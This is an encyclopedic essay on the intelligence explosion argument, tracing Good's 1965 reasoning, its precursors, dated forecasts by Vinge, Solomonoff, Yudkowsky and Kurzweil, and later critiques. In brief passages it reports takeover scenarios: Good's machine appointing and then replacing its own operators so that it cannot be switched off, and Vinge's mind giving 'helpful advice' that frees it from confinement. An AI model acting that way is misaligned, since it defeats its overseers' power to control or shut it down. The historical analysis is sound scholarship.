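# The Intelligence Explosion Argument and the Objection That It Rests on an Unexplained Future Event

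## Good's argument of 1965 and its forerunners

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability that occurs because each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) helps to build a better one. The British statistician Irving John Good (1965) named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have argued over it since, and some have predicted when the explosion will happen. Critics object that any such forecast depends on an earlier event, usually the arrival of a machine that can take over its designers' work, and that nobody explains how this event will come about. Defenders reply that the explosion comes after smarter-than-human AI (AI that outperforms the best people at most intellectual work, including AI research) and plays no part in producing it.

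Intelligence here means the ability to reason, learn, plan and solve unfamiliar problems, whether or not the system is conscious. AI research is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. Recursive self-improvement occurs when an AI does this research and the improved AI that results goes on to make further improvements. A trigger event is an event that must happen before the rapid growth predicted in a forecast can begin. In Good's version, it is the construction of the first ultraintelligent machine.

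### The argument and its premises

Good stated the whole argument in three sentences near the start of a paper more than fifty pages long. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
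4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make".
6. This last conclusion holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, later took the same paragraph as the basis for a fuller reconstruction.

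The claim is conditional. It describes what would follow once an ultraintelligent machine exists, but gives no reason to think that anyone will build one. Good believed that someone would, more probably than not within the twentieth century, but he wrote this some forty-five pages later, in a section of conclusions that he described as primarily his own opinions. A reader can therefore accept either the argument or the date without accepting both.

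Docility is a condition for the machine to be the "last invention", not for the explosion, which on Good's account would happen whether or not the machine was docile. The condition is also odd, because the people who build the machine are to learn from it how to control it. Some retellings leave the condition out. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, ends the quotation just before it. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, proposed an association to deal with the dangers of such machines and explained why being ready to switch off the power would not be enough. The machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators, see that they were well paid, and in time replace them with robots.

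### The steps that Good assumed

The reasoning is fairly secure up to the claim that the machine could design better machines than people can. A machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity would, by definition, surpass them at machine design. It is a little less certain that it could design a machine better than itself. People would have designed it, and a better designer should be able to improve on their best work, unless that work was already close to some limit.

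Good gave no argument for the next step, from "can design a better machine" to "explosion". An explosion requires the design process to repeat without the gains dwindling. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a better successor, that successor designs a machine that improves on it by half as much, and the gain keeps halving with each new design. Every machine designs a better one, as the argument requires, but the total improvement never reaches twice the first gain, so there is no explosion. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later drew from Good's paragraph the question of whether real gains would shrink like this or compound.

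The argument also assumes that the machines would improve quickly. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". A chain of ever better machines meets that definition only if each machine quickly produces the next, and the 1965 paper contains no estimate of how long that would take.

Designing a machine is also only part of making one. Good expected people to arrive at the first ultraintelligent machine by successive approximation, through speculation, theory and experiment, and he warned that without better theory the amount of experimentation might be prohibitive. An ultraintelligent machine would presumably choose its experiments better than its makers did, but it would still have to run them on equipment that somebody had built and paid for. Good came close to addressing this only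 once, when he discussed a science fiction story about a machine that refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment", but he did not discuss where the equipment would come from.

Good comes closest to giving support for the explosion in a remark about cost. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had argued on television in August 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a man would not be worth building, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could, "at double the cost", build an ultraintelligent one. If he was right, ability rises very steeply with resources around the human level, and modest extra resources might make a machine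 much more capable. But Good did not say where the factor of two came from, and a steep rise near the human level does not show that the rise stays steep far above it, where the explosion is supposed to take place.

### Earlier versions

Parts of the argument are older than 1965. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a radio discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester, Turing (1951) expected that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, and he concluded that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Turing's argument lacks the feedback loop in Good's, because the machines improve by learning and talking rather than by designing their successors.

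John von Neumann, another founder of computer science, came closer to the loop in lectures of 1949 about automata that build other automata. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2012), lists the lectures as a precursor. Von Neumann held that an automaton below a certain critical size can only produce something simpler than itself. Above that size, the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". The passage describes a threshold and a chain reaction beyond it, though von Neumann was discussing complexity and reproduction, not predicting a rise in intelligence.

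Good worked towards the argument over more than a decade. In a review of a book on calculating machines in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) guessed that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior if it "could do its own programming". Good (1959) described the explosion in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture he gave at IBM on December 17, 1958. He said that people could put a "good enough" machine, costing perhaps $100 million, to work designing a better one, and that an explosion would then "clearly occur". People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result would be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human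 beings.

In the lecture, Good also gave a reason to expect a sudden change that he did not repeat in 1965. He thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having large numbers of excellent ones. He valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers because useful partial successes would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. This argument would apply even if the machines never designed anything.

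Good's 1962 essay gives the most detailed route to the trigger event. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, since evolution had taken billions of years to produce the human baby, with only the last million in human form. People could probably then build a machine with a baby's latent intelligence at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a further small percentage. They would educate this machine, show it how it was built and have it design a successor that was both bigger and much cheaper to run or build. Medicine and other pressing fields would then advance greatly every month.

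In the same essay he considered what might stop this. If machine intelligence had a ceiling, machines could still store and find information, translate languages, and write uninspired music and poetry, but explosive progress would have to come from specially bred human geniuses. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. In a note he allowed that a brain, real or artificial, might have insurmountable problems of organisation beyond a certain number of neurons, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. One of the book's editors added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. Good left out both remarks in 1965, although they bear directly on the step to an explosion.

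The trigger event also changed between versions. In the 1958 lecture, the machine only had to be good enough at designing machines. By 1965, Good required a machine far better than every person at every intellectual activity. The stricter requirement makes the argument tidier, because skill in machine design then follows from the definition. It also puts the trigger event further away than necessary, since a machine that was superb at designing computers but very bad at poetry might start the same process.

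### How the first machine was to come about

Good spent most of his 1965 paper trying to explain the trigger event. He opened by claiming that human survival depends on "the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", then said that designing one would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He offered what he called a subassembly theory to make the brain somewhat less mysterious.

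Good's theory modifies one by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb proposed that a single element of thought corresponds to a cell assembly, a very large group of neurons that fire together for up to about half a second. Hebb's student P. M. Milner pointed out that assemblies would fill the whole cortex unless neurons could also inhibit one another, so Good assumed that an active assembly inhibits most activity elsewhere. A familiar word might have its own assembly. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups within each assembly that stay active after it has broken up, typically for about ten seconds. Two assemblies can share subassemblies, which largely make up the association between one thought and another. The next thought depends on sensory input, the currently dominant assembly, and the subassemblies still active from the last several thoughts.

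One of his examples is reciting several hundred digits of pi. Suppose the brain has one assembly for each of the ten digits. It needs more than the last digit to choose the next one, because the digit after a 6 varies. The last six digits are enough as long as no run of six occurs twice in the stretch; 415926, for example, is always followed by 5. If subassemblies fade at different rates, those still active at any moment hold a record of the last six digits, which is enough to select the right assembly.

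Good treated recall in general as a statistical problem, like finding a document in a library from a few index terms. The probability of a memory, given some clues, depends on how probable it was beforehand and on how much information each clue supplies. On a logarithmic scale, these quantities add up if the clues are independent; otherwise the sum needs correction terms for pairs of clues, triples and so on. He suggested that the brain's "magical proficiency" in recall came from how well it handles these corrections, which the shared subassemblies would embody.

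Good included meaning in his theory because it makes storage more economical. He identified what a statement means to a listener with the subassemblies that it leaves active. If people can word each proposition in a hundred different ways, a brain that stored the associations between wordings would need 10,000 of them for every association between propositions. A brain or machine that stores meanings does not need these extra associations, which is why Good was interested in semantics in a paper about a machine that was likely to be very expensive.

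Good based the design of his proposed machine on this theory. It would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, with millions of units working in parallel, because Good doubted that anything else could match the brain at recall. Very small radio transmitters and receivers might connect the artificial neurons, with the accuracy of the tuning representing the strength of each connection. When a connection contributed to a success, its strength would have a small chance of moving up one step, and when it was idle, a small chance of moving down. A human teacher would train the machine with positive and negative reinforcement, much as one brings up a child, which would be easier if the machine had something like a robot's body. A conventional computer would handle the more formal operations. Good thought that reaching the intelligence of an ape would be most of the struggle, and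 that the remaining steps, including language, would then be comparatively easy.

Good made a serious attempt to explain the trigger event, but nothing in his theory shows that a network built according to it would reach human ability, let alone far surpass it. He promised no blueprint, and he warned that the numbers he put into the theory were illustrative. He also thought that designers might get by with less understanding, since money and complexity could substitute for ingenuity. A carelessly designed machine of ten trillion components might do as well as a well-designed one of a billion. He got several features of the machine right. The leading AI systems of today are very large artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel hardware, are fluent in ordinary language and learn partly by reinforcement. However, they were not developed from the subassembly theory, and they do not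 have the radio links between neurons that Good suggested.

### Money and dates

The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good used this as a unit and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a megakeynes, or a million times as much, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might instead make the human race redundant.

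Good also explained, mostly by guesswork, who would pay for the machine and why. He estimated that simulating all of a man's neurons, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes, about 100 million pounds, and suspected that even this might be hard to raise "without first building the machine". He thought close partnerships between people and computers could get round this difficulty. He expected them to produce the best intellectual work until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, and thought that by about 1980 their achievements would probably encourage large grants for further development.

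Good's dates were also guesses. In his 1958 lecture, he estimated that developing a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until somewhere between 1972 and 1988. The estimate assumed that it would happen within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. His 1962 essay gave a single year, 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, and in 1970 he still expected it within a few decades.

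Nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century, so Good's 1965 forecast failed. He had claimed only that the machine was more likely than not, so one miss is weak evidence against his judgment, but the guesses of 1958 and 1962 were also too early. The failure counts against his view of how quickly brain theory, electronics and funding would come together. It does not count against his conditional argument, because that argument describes the consequences of a machine that nobody had built.

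Later readers did not always keep the two claims apart. In his essay *Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument about what would follow and his sentence about the twentieth century as a single passage, with an ellipsis between them.

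## How the argument became a dated forecast, 1983 to 2005

Good guessed when an ultraintelligent machine would be built. From the 1980s, several writers tried to calculate the date, mostly from the falling price of computing, and "singularity" became the usual name for the event. The term comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function is undefined, as 1/x is at zero.

The word "singularity" first appeared in this connection in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam gave no date for this and did not mention intelligent machines. Later writers credit von Neumann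 with the word, though Ulam's wording leaves open which of the two men used it.

### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge tied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. He thought the prospect already troubled science fiction writers, who needed a nuclear war to hold back progress if they wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead. In 2001 he distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Both men expected a future that people could not know, but Vinge thought the basic cause would be the creation of something smarter than humans, while von Neumann had been thinking of technical progress in general.

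In 1983 Vinge wrote only that superhuman intelligence would come "soon". Vinge (1993) gave dates in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2030 limit has not yet passed.

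Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence could arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent. A large network might "wake up", together with its users, as a superhuman entity. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge saw the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, and he thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than building AI from scratch. But the first three routes depend largely on better hardware, so a stall in hardware would delay most of them at once.

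The date also depends on hardware. Vinge derived it mainly from the steady improvement of computers over several decades, citing a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own range for superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, is almost the same, which leaves hardly any time to develop the software. Yet he expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and thought that self-aware machines would probably not arrive until computers were substantially more powerful than brains.

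Vinge said what he would expect to see if he was wrong. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, in which case the computers of 1992 might have had only a ten-billionth of a brain's computing power. If that was true, he expected hardware progress to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Computing has kept getting cheaper since then, so this particular sign did not appear.

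Vinge used the hardware trend to estimate roughly when the trigger event would happen, but the trend did not explain how. He expected the event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, who might think they were "just tweaking some parameters".

Vinge's other main claim was that people cannot predict what comes afterwards. He compared the change to the appearance of humans among the animals. Natural selection works by trial and error in the real world, whereas people can simulate the results of an action in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds that could run such simulations far more quickly would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals, and that people would have to discard their models of the future.

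He did not apply this strictly. In the same paper he predicted that progress would become much faster, that the new entities would not be anyone's tools, and that attempts to confine them would fail. He argued that a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. These are predictions about life after the singularity, so his position makes more sense as a claim that people could foresee some general tendencies but not particulars.

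### Researchers that are programs

Vinge expected progress to speed up after the event but did not calculate by how much. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of inductive inference, had already tried to. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described a community of computer scientists that includes both people and machines. Let c be its size, with c = 1 for the human community alone. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, with x = 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then:

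dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

The first equation says that the community grows by however much research capacity the money buys. The second says that computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set the constant A at 0.1733, so that a community of size 1 doubles computing power per dollar every four years, which was roughly the rate at the time. If machines double the size of the community, the next doubling takes about two years. Combining the equations gives:

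dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, it grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so it reaches infinity at a definite time, unlike a quantity that grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to itself. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years if R = 1, which means that a year's spending at the starting price buys capacity equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of the money it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. The wait therefore depends only weakly on spending, since spending a hundred times less makes it less than five times as long.

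To turn this into a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. At that price, ten thousand artificial researchers would have cost $100 billion. If prices fell a thousandfold in forty years, the same researchers would cost $100 million in about 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, so the "infinity point" would come about 11 years later, in the mid-2030s.

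He did not take the infinity literally. Infinities in science usually show that the equations have broken down, and he thought the critical assumption here was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Upcoming technologies might continue the trend for several more orders of magnitude, but beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He settled for growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years, which he compared to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear power, computers and the other major advances of the previous century in a single year.

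The calculation also assumes that someone has written the software by the time the hardware is affordable. Solomonoff thought the main bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which might take 1 to 50 years, though 2 to 25 was much more likely. He expected machines that could usefully work on improving themselves to follow within perhaps five or ten years, and machines with roughly human ability in several fields a few years later. But Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat had failed to get his program Eurisko to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

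Yudkowsky put forward a simpler version in 1996 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. The economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, quoted it in order to criticise it. The argument starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. If the researchers are themselves programs, Yudkowsky reasoned, it will double every two years of the researchers' own time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then run twice as fast and get through their next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

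2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After n doublings, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed, so the computers' speed goes to infinity four years after they match human researchers. Only the artificial researchers' speed has to change in this model, whereas in Solomonoff's their number also grows because money keeps buying more of them.

The faster progress is a more important part of the result than the infinity, and it would occur even if physical limits stopped the doublings after the fifth. Five doublings would make computers 32 times as fast. They would take ten years at the old pace but less than four if the researchers sped up along with their computers.

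The argument assumes that human-equivalent AI already exists. Another subscriber to the list, replying to Hanson the same day, explicitly stated this as one of the starting conditions. The four years are counted from when machines reach human equivalence, and the calculation does not include a date for that. The loop is much weaker while the researchers are human, because faster computers are only better tools for them. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky argued that if engineers at the chipmaker Intel could use only computers from 1998, their rate of progress would not fall to anywhere near its 1998 level.

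It also assumes that only thinking speed limits progress. Chip designers have to build prototypes, run tests and wait for factories, which takes calendar time however fast the designers think. If manufacturing added three months to every generation, the series would run 2.25, 1.25, 0.75 years and so on. Every term would be longer than three months, so the total would grow without limit. Computing speed would eventually double about every three months, but it would never reach infinity. The philosopher Toby Ord has since given a more detailed analysis of cycles that shrink to zero.

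Hanson objected that computing power is not the same as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that each doubling would keep taking two subjective years. The starting condition partly answers the first objection, because it assumes the machines are already as intelligent as people. It does not address the second. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the last, the gain in speed would only cancel the extra work, and every doubling would still take two calendar years.

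Yudkowsky later accepted much of this. The day after Hanson's message, Yudkowsky (1996) had announced his essay *Staring Into the Singularity*, which included a version of the scenario. When Hanson criticised the essay, Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998) that he had meant the scenario only as an illustration of positive feedback. He agreed that he had no justification for assuming that the doublings would continue forever, or that AIs would have the same doubling time as people. But he also called the projection pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed.

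### Kurzweil's dates

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated trends that were already under way, a method that does not need human-equivalent AI to start the process. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he explains these trends by what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes it easier to design the next. This is also a feedback loop, but by his account it was operating long before anyone built a transistor.

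Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that a century of progress at today's rate would take only 25 years. The figure is right if progress runs at twice today's rate throughout the first decade, four times in the second and eight times in the third. If the rate instead rises smoothly from today's level, the same progress takes about 30 years. The difference is small, but it shows that dates obtained this way depend on details of the method as well as on the trend.

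Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the singularity at about 2045. He uses "singularity" to mean a merger in which people add artificial neurons to their brains and expand their intelligence enormously. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation for 2045 as follows.

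1. All human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world will be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year's new machines will match the capacity of all human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains today.
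4. Kurzweil regards the change in the 2030s as too small to count as a singularity, but the change in the 2040s as profound enough.

AI Impacts found it unclear why the threshold should be a billion. If machines with the capacity of all humanity were being added every year in the early 2030s, one might expect the disruption to begin then. The figure makes more sense as an upper limit, by which something drastic should already have happened.

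The third step also requires a great deal of acceleration. For the computing power that $1,000 buys to rise a billionfold in about fifteen years, it has to double roughly every six months. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which is about one doubling every sixteen months. At that pace the billionfold rise would take about forty years, which would move the singularity to around 2070. Kurzweil expects the pace to increase, so he is not contradicting himself, but the 2045 date depends on this increase, and the pace he reports since 2005 is well below the one required.

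Moravec (1998), whose work Vinge had used, made a similar forecast for hardware in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. He predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s, and argued that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better computers. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough on its own, and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because the resolution of brain scans and the size of the resulting databases were doubling about every year. AI Impacts pointed out that he never compared this progress with progress in hardware or measured it in years, so his argument does not show that the software would be ready in time.

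Kurzweil has not moved his dates. In *The Singularity is Nearer* he wrote that the world was still on schedule for 2045, and according to the Hungarian news site ma.hu (2026), in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, he still held to both dates in September 2026. His book also explained that "singularity" was a metaphor for a change people cannot yet comprehend and did not mean that progress would become infinite. Some critics describe the singularity more mathematically. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), for example, explains the name by a function that shoots off towards infinity. That description fits Solomonoff's equations and Yudkowsky's sum better than it fits Kurzweil's exponential curves.

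The 2029 date looks much more plausible in late 2026 than it did at first. TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* notes that leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought human-level AI would take much longer but have since changed their minds. A profile in the NZ Herald described the world as still waiting for a machine to discover its own mathematical theorem, but AI systems have now proved several famous conjectures. Some economists remain unconvinced. John Quiggin wrote in *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026) that superhuman AI was, like fusion power, twenty years away.

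Whether Kurzweil is right will depend partly on the standard used. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* quotes him as saying that an AI will pass "a valid Turing test" in 2029, meaning that judges could not tell it from a person in conversation. TIME gives the forecast as matching human intelligence in every domain, a considerably harder standard that no AI has yet met. With three years left, the forecast could still come true. His account of the software has fared worse, since the leading systems came from training very large neural networks on data, not from copying the brain from scans. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, that will be evidence that hardware trends are a useful guide to timing, but not that Kurzweil correctly explained how it would happen.

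### Three meanings of "singularity"

By 2005 the word "singularity" covered several different claims. Yudkowsky (2007) separated three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim. He thought the core claims supported one another but the strong claims tended to conflict. For instance, someone who predicts the world of 2099 by extending today's computing trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes that such a world is predictable and that the new minds will not speed up the trend.

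The schools also differ in how they treat the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Some forecasts derive it from something else, while others have to assume it or explain it separately. Critics who object that a forecast rests on an unexplained future event have a case only against the second kind.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so change will be faster in the future than it was in the past. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which allow people to predict when new technologies will arrive. In this view, smarter-than-human AI results from growth that needs no special event to start it, and the forecaster reads its arrival date off the curve. Critics can still ask whether the curve will continue and whether more computing produces more intelligence, but these objections are different from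 the objection that the argument rests on an unexplained future event.

The *event horizon* is Vinge's meaning of "singularity", and Yudkowsky identified it as the original one. The core claim is that minds better than human ones would make the future different in kind from anything before. The strong claim is that the future is then absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent. The argument assumes smarter-than-human AI and concludes that the future is unpredictable. It does not imply a date, so Vinge had to take his from the hardware trend, which belongs to another meaning of the word, accelerating change. He left the trigger event largely unexplained.

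Yudkowsky attributed the *intelligence explosion* meaning of "singularity" to Good and himself. Its core claim is Good's feedback loop, extended to any technology that improves intelligence, including links between brains and computers. The strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process goes far beyond human ability before reaching physical limits. The argument takes smarter-than-human AI as an input and derives the explosion from it. Solomonoff's infinity point and Yudkowsky's four years are likewise counted from the arrival of machines that can do human research.

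Good's claim was conditional, so he did not have to explain how the first ultraintelligent machine would be built, but anyone who gives a date for the explosion does. Solomonoff tried to do so with his list of milestones. Yudkowsky's explanation in 1998 rested mostly on confidence in his own abilities. He expected the singularity to happen, he wrote, "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He claimed that with computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

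## The objection of the unexplained event and the reply about order, 2006 to 2025

Sceptics had no way to check Yudkowsky's confidence in his own abilities, and other forecasts offered similarly little to check about how the first smarter-than-human AI would appear. From 2006 onwards, critics objected to this gap in different ways. Some complained that forecasters gave no cause for the event, others that nobody could know its date. A few argued that an intelligence explosion would already have happened if it were possible. These complaints need separate answers. Seismologists, for instance, can explain what causes an earthquake without being able to predict when the next one will come.

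### Hand-waving and faith

In Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* (2014), the journalist Erik Sofge observed that science fiction writers tend to skip over how a machine mind comes into being. Vinge spent pages of his novella *True Names* (1981) on a battle with an AI called the Mailman but only a few paragraphs on its origin. A government agency had abandoned a security program and accidentally left behind a piece that slowly grew. In the film *The Terminator*, a military system simply "got smart". Sofge thought that forecasters made the same omission when they pointed to fast-improving computers and treated machine intelligence as the inevitable result. He described this first as "hand-waving" and then as faith.

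Novelists' omissions are weak evidence about what engineers can do. Sofge had better evidence in the record of failed predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon expected a computer to beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, predicted human-level AI in three to eight years. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they do not show that the event has no possible cause. Sofge did not claim that machine minds were impossible.

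His reasons for thinking them far off have held up poorly. He argued that nearly every path to superhuman machines required knowledge of the human brain, which neuroscientists barely understood. He also quoted the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, who said that engineers were only building "better and better specialized systems". Neuroscientists still do not understand the brain well, yet a single AI model can now hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems.

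Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, had already made the charge of faith more precise. By the singularity they meant the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, within a century or so. They distinguished three ways of believing in something momentous that nobody has yet seen. A rationalist believes in it only on the strength of a deductive argument, an empiricist only after perceiving it directly, and a fideist without evidence or even against it. They found no sound argument for the singularity, and they thought observation counted against it, since a sharp toddler used natural language far better than any machine. They concluded that belief in the singularity was fideism, which might be acceptable in religion but not in science.

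Nobody can perceive a future event, so the empiricist test would rule out every forecast. The rationalist test is more reasonable, because the Bringsjords allowed weaker forms of it in which an argument can fall short of proof. But the result then depends on how good the arguments are, and the label "fideist" adds nothing. Their fullest argument was against the claim that people will build human-level AI. They suggested that brains might compute things that no standard computer can, in which case AI running on standard computers would never reach human level. This possibility shows only that the claim is not certain.

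Vinge replied that claims about future technology can seldom be proved or settled by a decisive experiment. He thought it was sensible to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. The Bringsjords chose language ability as their sign, and the leading AI models now use language far better than a toddler does.

### Breakthroughs without a timetable

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2006 that no exponential curve could be used to date the singularity. He pointed out in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium and reposted twenty years later, that exponential growth looks the same from every point. If computers double in power every two years, they become 32 times as powerful in any ten-year period, whether it starts in 1950 or in 2040. On an ordinary chart the curve seems to turn vertical near the right-hand edge, but if someone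 redraws the chart ten years later, that stretch looks flat and a new vertical one has appeared. Kelly concluded that the singularity, in the sense of a moment when progress takes off, is always near and never arrives. Shermer made a similar complaint as a joke in *In the Year 9595*: "we are 10 years away ... and always will be".

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that the curve is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he argued that a doubling has larger effects when it starts from a higher level. When the network that preceded the internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Growth from 10 million to 20 million looked identical on a logarithmic chart but changed the world far more.

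Kurzweil was right about this, but if the date depends on the level at which computing becomes transformative, a forecaster needs an argument for that level, and the trend does not supply one. Kelly's objection does not apply to Solomonoff's equations or Yudkowsky's sum, in which, once machines can do human research, growth is faster than exponential and reaches a definite moment. Kelly does not deny that such machines will come. He expects people to get AI, wonder why the singularity never followed, and one day realise that it has already happened.

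Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves raised the question of software again in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They accepted that machines might one day surpass all human abilities but expected it to take a very long time. According to the reconstruction of their argument in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, human-level AI requires software as well as hardware. To get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding it by 2045, Kurzweil's date, would require science to accelerate enormously. Allen and Greaves saw no reason to expect this, because discovery is irregular and depends on unpredictable insights. A steady trend in chip prices therefore can't be used to predict when the software will arrive.

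Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil had outlined an answer about the software in his reply to Kelly, where he argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than the finished brain because it is in the genome, which contains only about 30 to 100 million bytes of information after compressing the repetition. He expected researchers to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years.

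Those twenty years have passed, and researchers have not done it. A design of limited size can still take a long time to discover, just as a short proof can take centuries to find. Allen and Greaves were therefore right about brain science, but they overestimated how much depended on it, since engineers built the leading AI systems without it.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, put the complaint more bluntly in a discussion of *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a 2011 list of objections and short replies. The commenter wrote that a prediction several decades ahead with no clear milestones on the way is "equivalent to a wild guess". Another participant replied by proposing milestones, including programs that produce valuable original work such as proofs, understand questions in ordinary language, fix bugs automatically, learn chess without being told the rules,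 and win at Turing tests.

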